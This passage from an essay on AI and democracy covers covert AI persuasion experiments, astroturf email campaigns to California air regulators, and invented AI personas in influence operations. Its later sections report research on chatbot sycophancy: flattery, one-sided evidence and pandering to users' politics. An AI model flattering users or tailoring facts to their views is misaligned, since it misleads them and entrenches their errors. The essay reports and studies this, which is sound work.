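The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment afterwards, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the forum banned undisclosed AI. They also doubted the experiment was necessary, since OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum without experimenting on unwitting people, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). In an email that eWeek quotes in *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the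 researchers apologised for breaking the rules but called the study "crucial" because of the subject's importance to society. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university at first stood by its approval but warned the lead researcher. It later promised an investigation.

The researchers' defence has some force, because paid volunteers who know they are in a study can't show how covert persuasion works on people who don't know. But it doesn't justify inventing a survivor. Real survivors give up some privacy when they speak, and others trust them partly for that reason. Inventing one exploits that trust and gives readers a reason to doubt the next person who tells such a story, which is a form of misrecognition. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias say in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in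 the Public Interest* that there is "no question" that the experiment was unethical. The researchers decided not to publish their results, so nobody outside the project can judge whether the invented identities persuaded anyone.

### Persuasion in everyday use

In nearly all the other experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. According to Nature Asia, participants in the election experiments also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Outside a study, few people would keep talking to a chatbot through 37 claims about a market hall.

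Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting much closer to ordinary life. They built a general-purpose assistant that 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used for trip planning, research and anything else they liked. After a month, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against their views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

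Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion on a basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, these effects would have equalled about 1 and 21 percentage points. The difference arose largely because the subject rarely came up during the covert persuasion. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant, 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never had a conversation that mentioned a basic income.

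This experiment did not test identity appeals, which might be easier to work into a conversation. An assistant can't easily bring up basic income in a conversation about a late bus, but it could remark that the council never thinks about people in the user's part of town. We don't know whether users would enjoy such remarks or find them creepy. Velez and colleagues also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, so the experiment still didn't quite match everyday use.

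The effects of open persuasion fade as well. About a third of the effect that Lin and colleagues found in the United States remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### When leaders gain from a divided public

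Persuasion might still get cheaper, and some political actors can repeat a message for years. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) concludes that a governing elite may want the public evenly split if the cost of moving public opinion falls.

In the model, the elite prefers one of two policies in each period, and its preference can reverse in the next as circumstances change. It needs the support of at least half the public. It can move public opinion, but the cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10.

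An example with invented numbers shows why division helps the council leadership. Suppose getting its way is worth 100 to the leadership each year, and shifting opinion by *x* points costs *x*²/4. The leadership wants to keep the market hall, and 60 per cent of residents agree, but there is an even chance that it will want to sell next year. If it does nothing now and then wants to sell, it will have to move opinion by 10 points at a cost of 25, so its expected cost is 12.5. If it instead spends 2.8 now to lower support for the hall to 56.7 per cent, its expected cost next year is 5.6, so it can expect to spend less in total (8.3) by weakening a majority that currently agrees with it.

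If 80 per cent of residents wanted to keep the hall, the leadership would not try to change their minds, because shifting such a large majority would cost more than it was worth. But if AI cut the cost of persuasion by three-quarters, the leadership would gain by lowering support to 70 per cent. Kunievsky proves more generally that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that opinion moves towards an even split faster when persuasion is cheaper.

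The result can change when two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power. The rival can easily win over an evenly divided public, so the elite in power may prefer a majority just large enough that overturning it isn't worth the cost. With the original numbers, that majority is 70 per cent. Cheaper persuasion raises the necessary majority, and once a shift of 50 points costs less than the policy is worth, no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, both elites then push the public towards an even split.

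The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on several assumptions. The elite's spending has to change opinion reliably, and Velez and colleagues' experiment suggests that even an assistant people use every week may struggle to do that covertly. The change also has to last until the elite needs it, but most of the AI's effect on opinion had gone within ten months. Kunievsky also assumes that only whoever is in power can persuade anyone, and that the public never punishes a leader for trying. Finally, he measures polarisation by how evenly opinion divides, so a city split evenly over a market hall counts as fully polarised even if everyone discusses it politely.

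The model also leaves out the wish for recognition. An elite that wanted to divide the public could do so with facts about parking. Telling the east side that the west side despises it might also work, and would probably cause more bitterness, but the model gives the elite no reason to choose that method.

### Exploiting the wish for recognition

Recognition may still play some role when facts persuade. Someone who gives a resident evidence treats her as capable of judging it, which is close to what Darwall meant by recognition respect. Vargiu and Nai note that people were most open to persuasion when the AI was polite and gave evidence. If a quarter of the evidence given to the resident is false, the respect is fake, though she may not find out.

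A campaign has little reason to flatter residents' identities instead of giving them facts if it wants to change their minds. It has more reason to try flattery if it wants existing supporters to sign, donate or turn up, though the petition experiment suggests that asking them when they plan to sign would work at least as well. Mobilizing supporters matters to whether AI intensifies the contest, because a contest can grow through new participants even if nobody changes sides.

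Campaigns will probably personalise their messages anyway. A gain of 0.43 points is tiny, but once a campaign has the data, an LLM can tailor the messages at almost no extra cost. Both sides would then address residents as pensioners, east-siders or members of a minority more often than they do now. An experiment with a single conversation can measure whether this changes residents' views on the market hall, but not whether years of it would make them think more about where their group ranks.

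## Automated activism and the weight given to citizens' messages

A campaign against the sale of the market hall has to persuade residents to oppose the sale and get the council to notice their opposition. Residents usually express it by writing letters, signing petitions and going to meetings. Campaigners can now also use software to write, personalise or send messages in citizens' names, a practice called automated activism. Some of those citizens say they never agreed to it.

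### Why officials pay attention to letters

A letter expresses an opinion, but it also shows that somebody cared enough to write it. Economists call this a costly signal, because people who care only a little won't take the trouble. A poll can measure how many people oppose a proposal, but it is a poor way to find out who would give up an evening to stop it. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, argues in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public consultation relies on "some friction, some effort", and that a mayor can't tell what really matters to people once AI has reduced the effort to zero.

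Suppose the council plans to sell the market hall and raise parking charges. A hundred residents object strongly to the sale and another hundred object mildly. Ten object strongly to the parking charges and 900 object mildly. Strong objectors will spend up to 150 minutes on the cause, and mild objectors up to five. The table shows how many would take each kind of action.

| Action | Time it takes | Opponents of the sale | Opponents of the charges |
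|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a letter unaided | 40 minutes | 100 | 10 |
| Sending a letter drafted by AI | 2 minutes | 200 | 910 |
| Attending a council meeting | 120 minutes | 100 | 10 |

When a letter takes 40 minutes to write, councillors receive ten times as many about the hall as about parking, and they can correctly infer that more people feel strongly about the hall. When it takes two minutes, everyone writes, and parking seems to be the bigger issue. The 910 letters about parking are honest, since all those residents dislike the charges, but only one in 91 comes from someone who cares strongly, whereas before every letter did.

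The hall's defenders then have a good reason to bring their supporters to a meeting. That restores the old ratio of 100 to 10, but the hundred people now spend 200 hours showing that they care, which used to take them about 67. Letters that are easy to write can therefore make politics more demanding for those who care most, without giving councillors better information. If forty of the hundred can't attend because they work evenings or have small children, councillors will also underestimate how many people care.

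Petitions with verified signatures take a different kind of effort. Signing takes a minute, but someone has to collect the names in person. Sanchez (2026) describes in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* how American residents used petitions to get most of that November's local data centre measures on the ballot. He calls a ballot probably the most verified form of public comment, because each voter is registered and officials count each vote once. He doesn't think AI caused the frustration behind the measures, and suspects that residents often turned to the ballot because the ordinary planning process seemed closed to them.

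The example also assumes that every letter has a willing author. If a campaign can send letters without asking the people whose names it uses, the number of letters may depend mainly on the size of its mailing list.

### The Southern California vote

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, rejected two rules to encourage households to replace gas heaters with electric ones. The rules set manufacturers a target of 30 per cent electric heat pumps by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid a fee on each gas appliance, which they would probably have passed on to buyers. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency estimated cleaner air would save about 2,500 lives. Many opponents worried about the cost of new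 appliances and the wiring to run them.

Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that sells software for advocacy campaigns and was hired by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant. Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. He did not answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who had paid for the campaign, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the newspaper's investigation.

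CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. The agency received about one email for every 25 people contacted, so the total alone doesn't suggest forgery. But agency staff noticed that one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own staff had written. They also noticed that several emails came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people.

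The staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the messages and three said they knew nothing about them.

The three denials are good evidence that something went wrong in those cases, but very weak evidence about the other 20,000 emails. Even if the five people who replied had been a random sample, the share of senders who knew nothing about the emails could plausibly be from 15 to 95 per cent. They probably weren't typical, because someone who discovers a forged letter has more reason to reply than someone who sent a real one. Those who denied sending an email might also have clicked a link months earlier and forgotten. The agency said it had too few replies to draw a conclusion, and CiviClick denies sending anything without consent.

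There is even less evidence that AI wrote the emails. CiviClick has advertised itself as the "first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", but that doesn't show that it used AI in this campaign. The Los Angeles Times said it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger later denied to Takemura and the newspaper that the campaign had used any, though he confirmed that CiviClick sells AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer, a clean-heating campaigner at the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial.

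Many people have since treated both points as settled. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill the case inspired, quotes a letter from associations of California cities and counties. The associations assert that a consultant used AI to generate the emails. They also say that "many" of the people the agency contacted were unaware of the emails, but the actual number was three.

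It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the result. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored article in the trade magazine, which potential clients would read. The board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules, and from the region's federal prosecutor, who had threatened a legal challenge.

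Mayor Patricia Lock Dawson of Riverside, who voted no, said she had talked to many residents and that the gas company was "just another voice". Legal Planet's *Why Do Heat Pumps Have a Bad Rap?* (2025) argues in response that those residents were repeating the gas company's misleading claims. If so, the wider publicity campaign may have mattered more than the emails. The board voted 7–5, and two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails could easily have mattered, but nobody has shown that they did.

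### The Bay Area emails

The evidence about consent is stronger for a much smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2023 the region's air district adopted rules that would gradually replace gas water heaters, eventually in 2.8 million homes. The Bay Area Council, a business association, organised the Common Sense Coalition, which used a platform called Speak4 to email the district's board members about its air pollution rules. Green (2026) reports at least 85 of these emails in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*.

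The San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’* reports that some of the supposed senders denied any involvement. The newspaper confirmed at least ten such cases, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. One of the ten, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said he felt as if someone were hacking him. Complaints about misrecognition are usually about being ignored, but his was that someone had taken part in his place and attributed an opinion to him. Speak4, like CiviClick, advertises its use of AI, but this doesn't establish that AI wrote the emails.

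Green also found that the oil company Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council did not answer questions about how it used the money. Takemura dates the emails to 2025, before this payment, so the payment is not evidence that Chevron financed them.

In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year. On 4 November the board kept the rule but delayed its start until January 2028, with some flexibility for poorer households.

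The supporters had organised too. Sierra Club's *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026) lists 9,394 petition signatures, 1,262 personalised messages, 10,000 phone calls and 146 people who turned up in person. About 64 people signed for each one who attended, which fits the idea that fewer people take part when it requires more effort. The phone calls fit less well, since calling takes more effort than signing, though organisers may have made calling very easy or asked people to call repeatedly. These are the campaign's own figures, and it would probably have done much of this organising even without the forged emails.

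Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both email campaigns. Takemura reported in mid-March 2026 that no formal investigation had begun. The Southern California agency has considered checking the old comments more aggressively and using a secure portal for new ones.

### Can officials recognise a machine-written letter?

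Officials could once spot many fake comments by their repetition. In 2017, bots sent the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, more than eight million comments urging it to repeal its rules requiring equal treatment of internet traffic. More than 90 per cent were duplicates. Others differed only in small ways, such as writing "FCC" in place of the agency's full name, as Schneier on Security (2021) describes. Three companies involved in fake comments agreed to pay nearly $4 million in fines. The bot campaign was an example of astroturfing, or disguising an organised or paid campaign as spontaneous action by ordinary people, and it needed no advanced AI.

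In 2020 the American political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner tested whether an LLM could make such letters harder to detect. They wrote letters on six political issues and used them to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to produce hundreds more. They sent about 35,000 emails, some written by people and some by GPT-3, to 7,200 state legislators. On three issues, legislators replied to both kinds about equally often. On the other three, they replied to the AI letters about 2 per cent less often on average.

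When Kreps and Kriner told the legislators about the experiment, some said they could identify AI letters because they knew how their constituents wrote. If so, this ability made little difference to how often legislators replied. But replies are a weak measure of influence, since an office may thank everyone who writes and then disregard the letters. The experiment also used GPT-3, which wrote much less convincingly than current chatbots, so officials today would probably find AI letters harder to identify.

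More recent evidence comes from real campaigns. According to Takemura, two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline in 2025, then learned that their constituents hadn't sent them and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick was also involved in that campaign.

Staff in Southern California examined the emails' language and technical data but still had to check with the supposed senders. Other agencies face similar difficulties. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that energy projects and environmental rules have attracted many comments, often written with automation or AI, and that some agencies are considering ways to screen them.

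These cases can't show how often officials are fooled, because a successful fake may never be discovered. Repeating the legislator experiment with a current model could help. It would be more useful if researchers also asked legislators how much support they thought each position had, since an inflated impression of support could affect their votes even if they never answered a letter.

### Invented people

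Reporters and officials could ask the real people named on the Californian emails whether they had written them, but they can't do this when the sender is invented. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a 2026 article in *Science*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn that one operator could soon run a large network of AI personas. Each would keep a consistent identity and remember earlier conversations. Together they could pursue a common goal, reply to real people and adapt to their responses, with little human supervision.

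Schroeder and colleagues are especially worried that such networks could fake a consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to believe, so they might change their views or keep quiet if they think they are in a minority. The same method could affect a group's sense of its status. If forty accounts sneer at the east side of the city, a resident there may conclude that her neighbours across town despise her, even though one operator runs all forty. This seems plausible, particularly since readers already tend to overestimate how outraged other users are. But the article is a warning, and it doesn't measure how many people such a network would deceive.

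OpenAI reported a more modest operation in October 2026, which The Record describes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these appeared to attract little attention.

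The difference makes sense, because readers can easily ignore a stranger's comment, while a published article appears to have an editor's approval and gives its author some of a journalist's status. The invented journalists, like the invented survivor in the Reddit experiment, exploited trust that real people had earned. But OpenAI's account covers only operations the company caught, and publication doesn't show that anyone read or believed the articles.

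### Help for people who struggle to write

Campaigners handed out ready-made letters long before AI, and still do. Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* asks supporters to send the air district a letter in favour of the heating rules. Someone who reads such a letter, agrees with it and sends it in her own name isn't deceiving anybody. A chatbot might even improve the letter, because she could ask for a version that mentions her son's asthma.

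The parking example also assumed that a letter takes everyone 40 minutes, which makes writing look fairer than it is. A retired lawyer might need only 15, while a cleaner who is still learning English might need three hours. Under the example's assumptions, the cleaner won't write even if she objects strongly, and councillors may mistake her silence for indifference. With AI, she can write in two minutes. So AI makes letters a worse measure of how much people care, but it also removes a bias against people who find writing hard.

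Public hearings have that bias too. Sanchez cites a study of 115 California cities which found that people who speak at hearings are older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than their communities as a whole. Kelly Hickler, a planner who co-chairs a professional group on community engagement, told Planning Magazine that online comments bring in people who have caring responsibilities or disabilities, or who work shifts. The California Assembly committee noted that AI may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. If officials respond to easily produced letters by listening mainly to those who attend hearings, they will again exclude some of these people.

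Making it easier to object can help the stronger side as well as the weaker one. The committee describes Objector, a British service that searches planning applications for grounds for objection, then writes letters and speeches for its users. Hannah and Paul George, a couple from Kent, designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a building near their home into a mosque. The service could help residents who can't afford a planning lawyer to challenge a developer. It could also help a majority block a religious minority's place of worship, although the minority could use similar software to answer the objections.

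### Identity checks and disclosure

An identity check can establish who sent a message, but not how much the sender cares. In the parking example, it would confirm that all 910 letters came from real residents, but it wouldn't show that 900 of them object only mildly. AI can also help a campaign collect real signatures, as the British petition experiment found. Identity checks therefore address forgery but do much less to restore the information that effort used to provide.

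The lightest checks require commenters to give a postcode or state their connection to the issue. Hickler favours these checks because people worry about personal data leaks and may not comment if they have to reveal too much. Requiring a postcode might stop a careless outsider, but a campaign that already has residents' addresses can get past it.

Stronger checks could require an official document or a verified account. These would exclude people without the right papers and discourage others with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a tenant who wants to complain about her landlord. California's open-meeting law for local government lets people comment under an alias or without giving their name or address. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the committee that officials probably couldn't identify AI comments accurately without violating commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition,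 which defends free speech, feared that an agency could mistake someone for an AI and leave her comment out of the record.

The more common forgery is, the easier a check is to justify. Suppose a check blocks 95 per cent of forged comments but also discourages 20 per cent of genuine commenters. If an agency would otherwise receive 1,000 genuine comments and 200 forged ones, the check removes 190 forgeries and loses 200 genuine comments. If there were 20,000 forgeries, it would remove 19,000 for the same loss. The five replies in Southern California can't show which situation is closer to the truth.

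An agency could instead accept comments freely and afterwards contact a random sample of the people named as senders. If 100 people answered and 60 said they had sent nothing, the estimated share of false comments would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, provided those who answered were typical. At the reply rate in Southern California, the agency would have to contact about 3,400 people to get 100 answers, and those who replied might still be unusual. Phoning people would probably work better than sending them another email.

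California's SB 1159 bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency or appeared before it, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The law also states that AI systems don't count as members of the public under the state's main open government laws. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they don't send many more than an ordinary person would. The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 0 and the Senate approved the final version by 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September.

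Protecting people's own use of AI is sensible, and the committee added that protection partly for people with disabilities. But the ban applies only to forgery that involves AI. If Clevinger is right that his company used none, the ban wouldn't have covered the Southern California emails even if CiviClick had forged them all, though other laws against fraud might. The law also lets agencies use a tool for detecting AI content. The committee says AI companies must provide this tool for images, audio and video, so it may be little help with emails. The committee was also unsure what the original bill would change, since no agency treats AI systems as people.

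Plummer told Planning Magazine that AI comments make all comments less credible, and that the safeguards against them discourage people from taking part. He called the result "a race to the bottom". Genuine commenters could end up getting less attention even though commenting takes them more work.

Disclosure might avoid some of this, depending on what people have to disclose. If everyone who used AI had to say so, officials might take the cleaner's letter less seriously than the lawyer's, though both wrote in good faith. Requiring campaigns to reveal who organised and paid for them would be more useful. If officials respond like the participants in the persuasion experiments, knowing a message's purpose will affect their judgement more than knowing that AI wrote it. The duty would also fall on organisers, who can handle the paperwork, so a resident who wrote on her own wouldn't have to prove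 anything.

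## Whether chatbots entrench or moderate their users' politics

A resident who asks a chatbot to help with a letter about the market hall will probably first tell it what she thinks of the sale. Unlike the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, this one has not been told to change her mind, so it may simply support her view. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts or a fair judge would support. If it is common in political conversations, chatbots could make people surer of themselves and less patient with opponents. But the same chatbot might also tell her that the hall loses money and needs a new roof, which her friends in the campaign never mention. Researchers have found evidence that chatbots can either entrench or moderate their users' politics, though some of the studies seem to contradict one another.

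### Why training on approval produces agreement

Sycophancy probably comes partly from the stage of training in which people judge a model's answers. Suppose raters compare two replies to the resident, one that agrees with her and one that points out a flaw in her argument, and prefer the agreeable reply 55 times in 100. The raters' preference is slight, but the training rewards the model for whatever scores higher, so a model that maximised its score would agree with her every time, not 55 per cent of the time. Developers limit how far this training can change a model, but it still pushes towards agreement.

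Raters do seem to prefer replies that agree with them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites evidence that people sometimes favour such replies even when they are no more truthful. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that sycophancy may also have other causes. A model may treat a request for help as a request for confirmation, or it may continue in the direction of the user's text because it learned by predicting what comes next. Nobody yet knows how much each cause matters.

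Sycophancy can start a validation loop, in which a chatbot's agreement makes a user more confident and, because she enjoys it, brings her back. Suppose a resident says that the council neglects the east side, and the chatbot agrees and offers an example. The next evening she returns with a bolder claim, that the council is running the district down on purpose so that developers can buy it cheaply, and the chatbot finds something to support that too. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model with the same sequence, in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief.

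If a chatbot company counts users' good ratings and return visits as success, it will train later versions to do more of what pleased them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that this has probably happened already.

### Certainty without a test

The resident doesn't have to be gullible for the loop to work. Suppose she starts with even odds that the council neglects the east side. She asks the chatbot and gets three supporting items, perhaps a closed library, a late bus and an unlit park. She treats each as twice as likely to turn up if the council neglects the district as if it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs, each item doubles her odds, so all three raise them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent.

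The items didn't test her belief, because the chatbot chose them to fit what she had said. It could have found three such items even in a city that treated every district alike. An item she would have received either way should not change her odds, so they should have stayed even.

A fair source would have helped her. Suppose two-thirds of its items support her suspicion if it is true and one-third if it is false, so that a supporting item is twice as likely when the suspicion is true. If the council is treating the district fairly, three items will typically include one that supports her suspicion and two that contradict it. Her odds would double once and halve twice, ending at 1 to 2, or a probability of 33 per cent.

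Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version. In their model, a user forms a hypothesis from what she has seen and tells the chatbot, which responds with data that the hypothesis predicts, not data from the world. If she doesn't realise this, she becomes more and more certain of whatever she happened to suggest. But the average belief among users who start with the same evidence doesn't change.

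Suppose 100 residents each think there is a 50 per cent chance that their council neglects the east side. Half of them try out the idea that it does with an agreeable chatbot, and the other half try out the idea that it doesn't. After enough conversation, each half is almost certain of the idea it tried out. The average belief is still 50 per cent, but residents who were all unsure are now split into two groups that strongly disagree.

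Batista and Griffiths tested the mechanism with a number puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and between rounds GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that followed the hidden rule. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" could discover the mistake from 2-8-14 but not from 8-10-12.

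| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from those that obeyed the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked, with no instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm. In another group, whose chatbot praised their thinking but had no instructions about sequences, 11.8 per cent found the rule. Praise alone therefore did no obvious harm, and the problem was the choice of evidence.

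Most people who received random sequences also failed, but they knew they were stuck. They were also the most likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating. About 16 per cent did, compared with 2 per cent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The difference may reflect how people respond to being wrong.

Batista and Griffiths think the effect could be weaker or stronger in politics than in a puzzle about even numbers, which has no stakes. People hold political beliefs more firmly, but developers also work hard to train models not to give offence. The participants had no other source of evidence, whereas the resident can walk round the east side and look.

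### Agreement in political conversations

The best evidence about politics comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, one with a chatbot instructed to question them, and one with a chatbot given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5, and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions* (Hedrih, 2026).

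Conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought they were unbiased, but thought the disagreeable ones were highly biased. Users are therefore unlikely to notice when a chatbot is reinforcing their views, because they see its agreement as neutrality and good judgement.

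In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for users' enjoyment. In the validation loop, then, selected evidence may be what makes people surer, while approval may be what brings them back. This fits the persuasion experiments, in which facts accounted for most of the effect.

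Agreeable chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. But at most half of a city's residents can be above its median in intelligence, and status depends on the esteem of other people, whose opinions the chatbot hasn't changed. If many residents think more highly of themselves, more of them will feel that others underrate them. Rathje and colleagues didn't test whether this happens or whether it makes anyone quarrelsome.

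The case for alarm is weakest for ordinary chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, read the results as showing that standard models have no effect on political attitudes. The experiments are good evidence that a chatbot instructed to agree can entrench people's views, but not that the products most people use have been doing so.

### Personal quarrels

The evidence that ordinary chatbots affirm people too readily is stronger for private life than for politics. Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared replies from 11 models with human judgements and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The figure is probably a gap in percentage points, because the human rate in one of the three collections was zero, and a percentage increase from zero cannot be calculated.

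That collection contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, including forging a supervisor's signature.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the one closest to ordinary use, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who had an agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had a critical one, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The agreeable chatbot affirmed people about as often as the leading products did, so its instructions didn't make it unrealistically flattering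 in this experiment.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the flattering chatbot was compared with a critical one. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* notes that the critical chatbot was instructed to criticise users politely. Some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people humbler rather than the flattering one making them prouder. Cheng, Lee and colleagues had no neutral comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

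None of these conflicts was political, but the results could still matter for politics. Agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and political opponents also sometimes need to apologise. If the notorious councillor asked such a chatbot about his latest insult, it might well tell him that he was being honest. However, people usually want to preserve their relationship with a sister, which gives a critical chatbot something to appeal to that may be missing in a quarrel with a political party.

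### Different answers for different users

An audit of political conversations found that chatbots were sycophantic even without instructions to agree. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a separate LLM play five kinds of American, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, and talk with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Each character spoke in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The characters never stated their ideology, but their opinions made it fairly easy to guess.

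The chatbots moved towards endorsing the character's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. They recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives and expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims. The pandering began quickly and was strongest for the extreme and confrontational characters. In some conversations the chatbots went on to encourage political action that matched the character's views.

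If chatbots treat people this way, they give the most encouragement to those most likely to start a fight. The status-driven people in Bor and Petersen's surveys tended to be more hostile and already talked about politics more than others did, so this encouragement would intensify the contest where it is already most bitter.

The 60 to 90 per cent figure is less worrying because some of the views that chatbots converged on were reasonable. One character believed that vaccines are broadly safe and that American elections are generally secure, and a chatbot that agrees with this character is correct. Even the populist's instructions included claims that a careful person could accept, such as that questioning an election can be a legitimate democratic act. A chatbot might accept that claim without accepting that the election was stolen. It is better evidence of pandering if a chatbot expresses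 different confidence in the same claim to different users, because the facts don't depend on who asks.

The characters were also unusually persistent. Bisbee and colleagues instructed them to convince the chatbot and to end the conversation once they thought they had succeeded or never would. Many real users ask a question, read the answer and leave. Because the characters were software, the audit shows what chatbots tell people but not what people believe afterwards.

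Another study, from MIT, concluded that 2024 models could be sensitive to users' steering on questions about elections and that developers had to balance responsiveness against neutrality (Fortune, 2025).

### The case that chatbots moderate

In March 2026 the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used tens of thousands of survey answers about policy and society to examine how the most popular chatbots shape political conversations. All of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions on both the left and the right. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left.

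He reports that this held even when the chatbots had information about a user's politics. The chatbots almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism, beliefs that are more common among people who post on social media than among the public as a whole.

James Rosen-Birch attacked the method in UnHerd (2026). By his account, the users were LLMs, and Burn-Murdoch gave half of them opinions drawn from the survey. Burn-Murdoch then estimated each user's opinion after the conversation by taking a weighted average of the user's starting position (80 per cent) and the chatbot's reply (20 per cent). He cited the large British persuasion experiment for this weighting, but Rosen-Birch says that experiment tested models instructed to persuade and doesn't support a general 20 per cent shift.

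The criticism is serious because the formula determines the result. On a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), a hardliner at 9 who hears a chatbot argue for 3 would move to 7.8 under the formula. If the chatbot instead panders to him by arguing for 8, and to a left-wing hardliner at −9 by arguing for −8, they move to 8.8 and −8.8, so both conversations count as moderating. In Batista and Griffiths's model, people who heard so much agreement would become surer of their positions, so the same replies can count as moderation in one study and as sycophancy in another.

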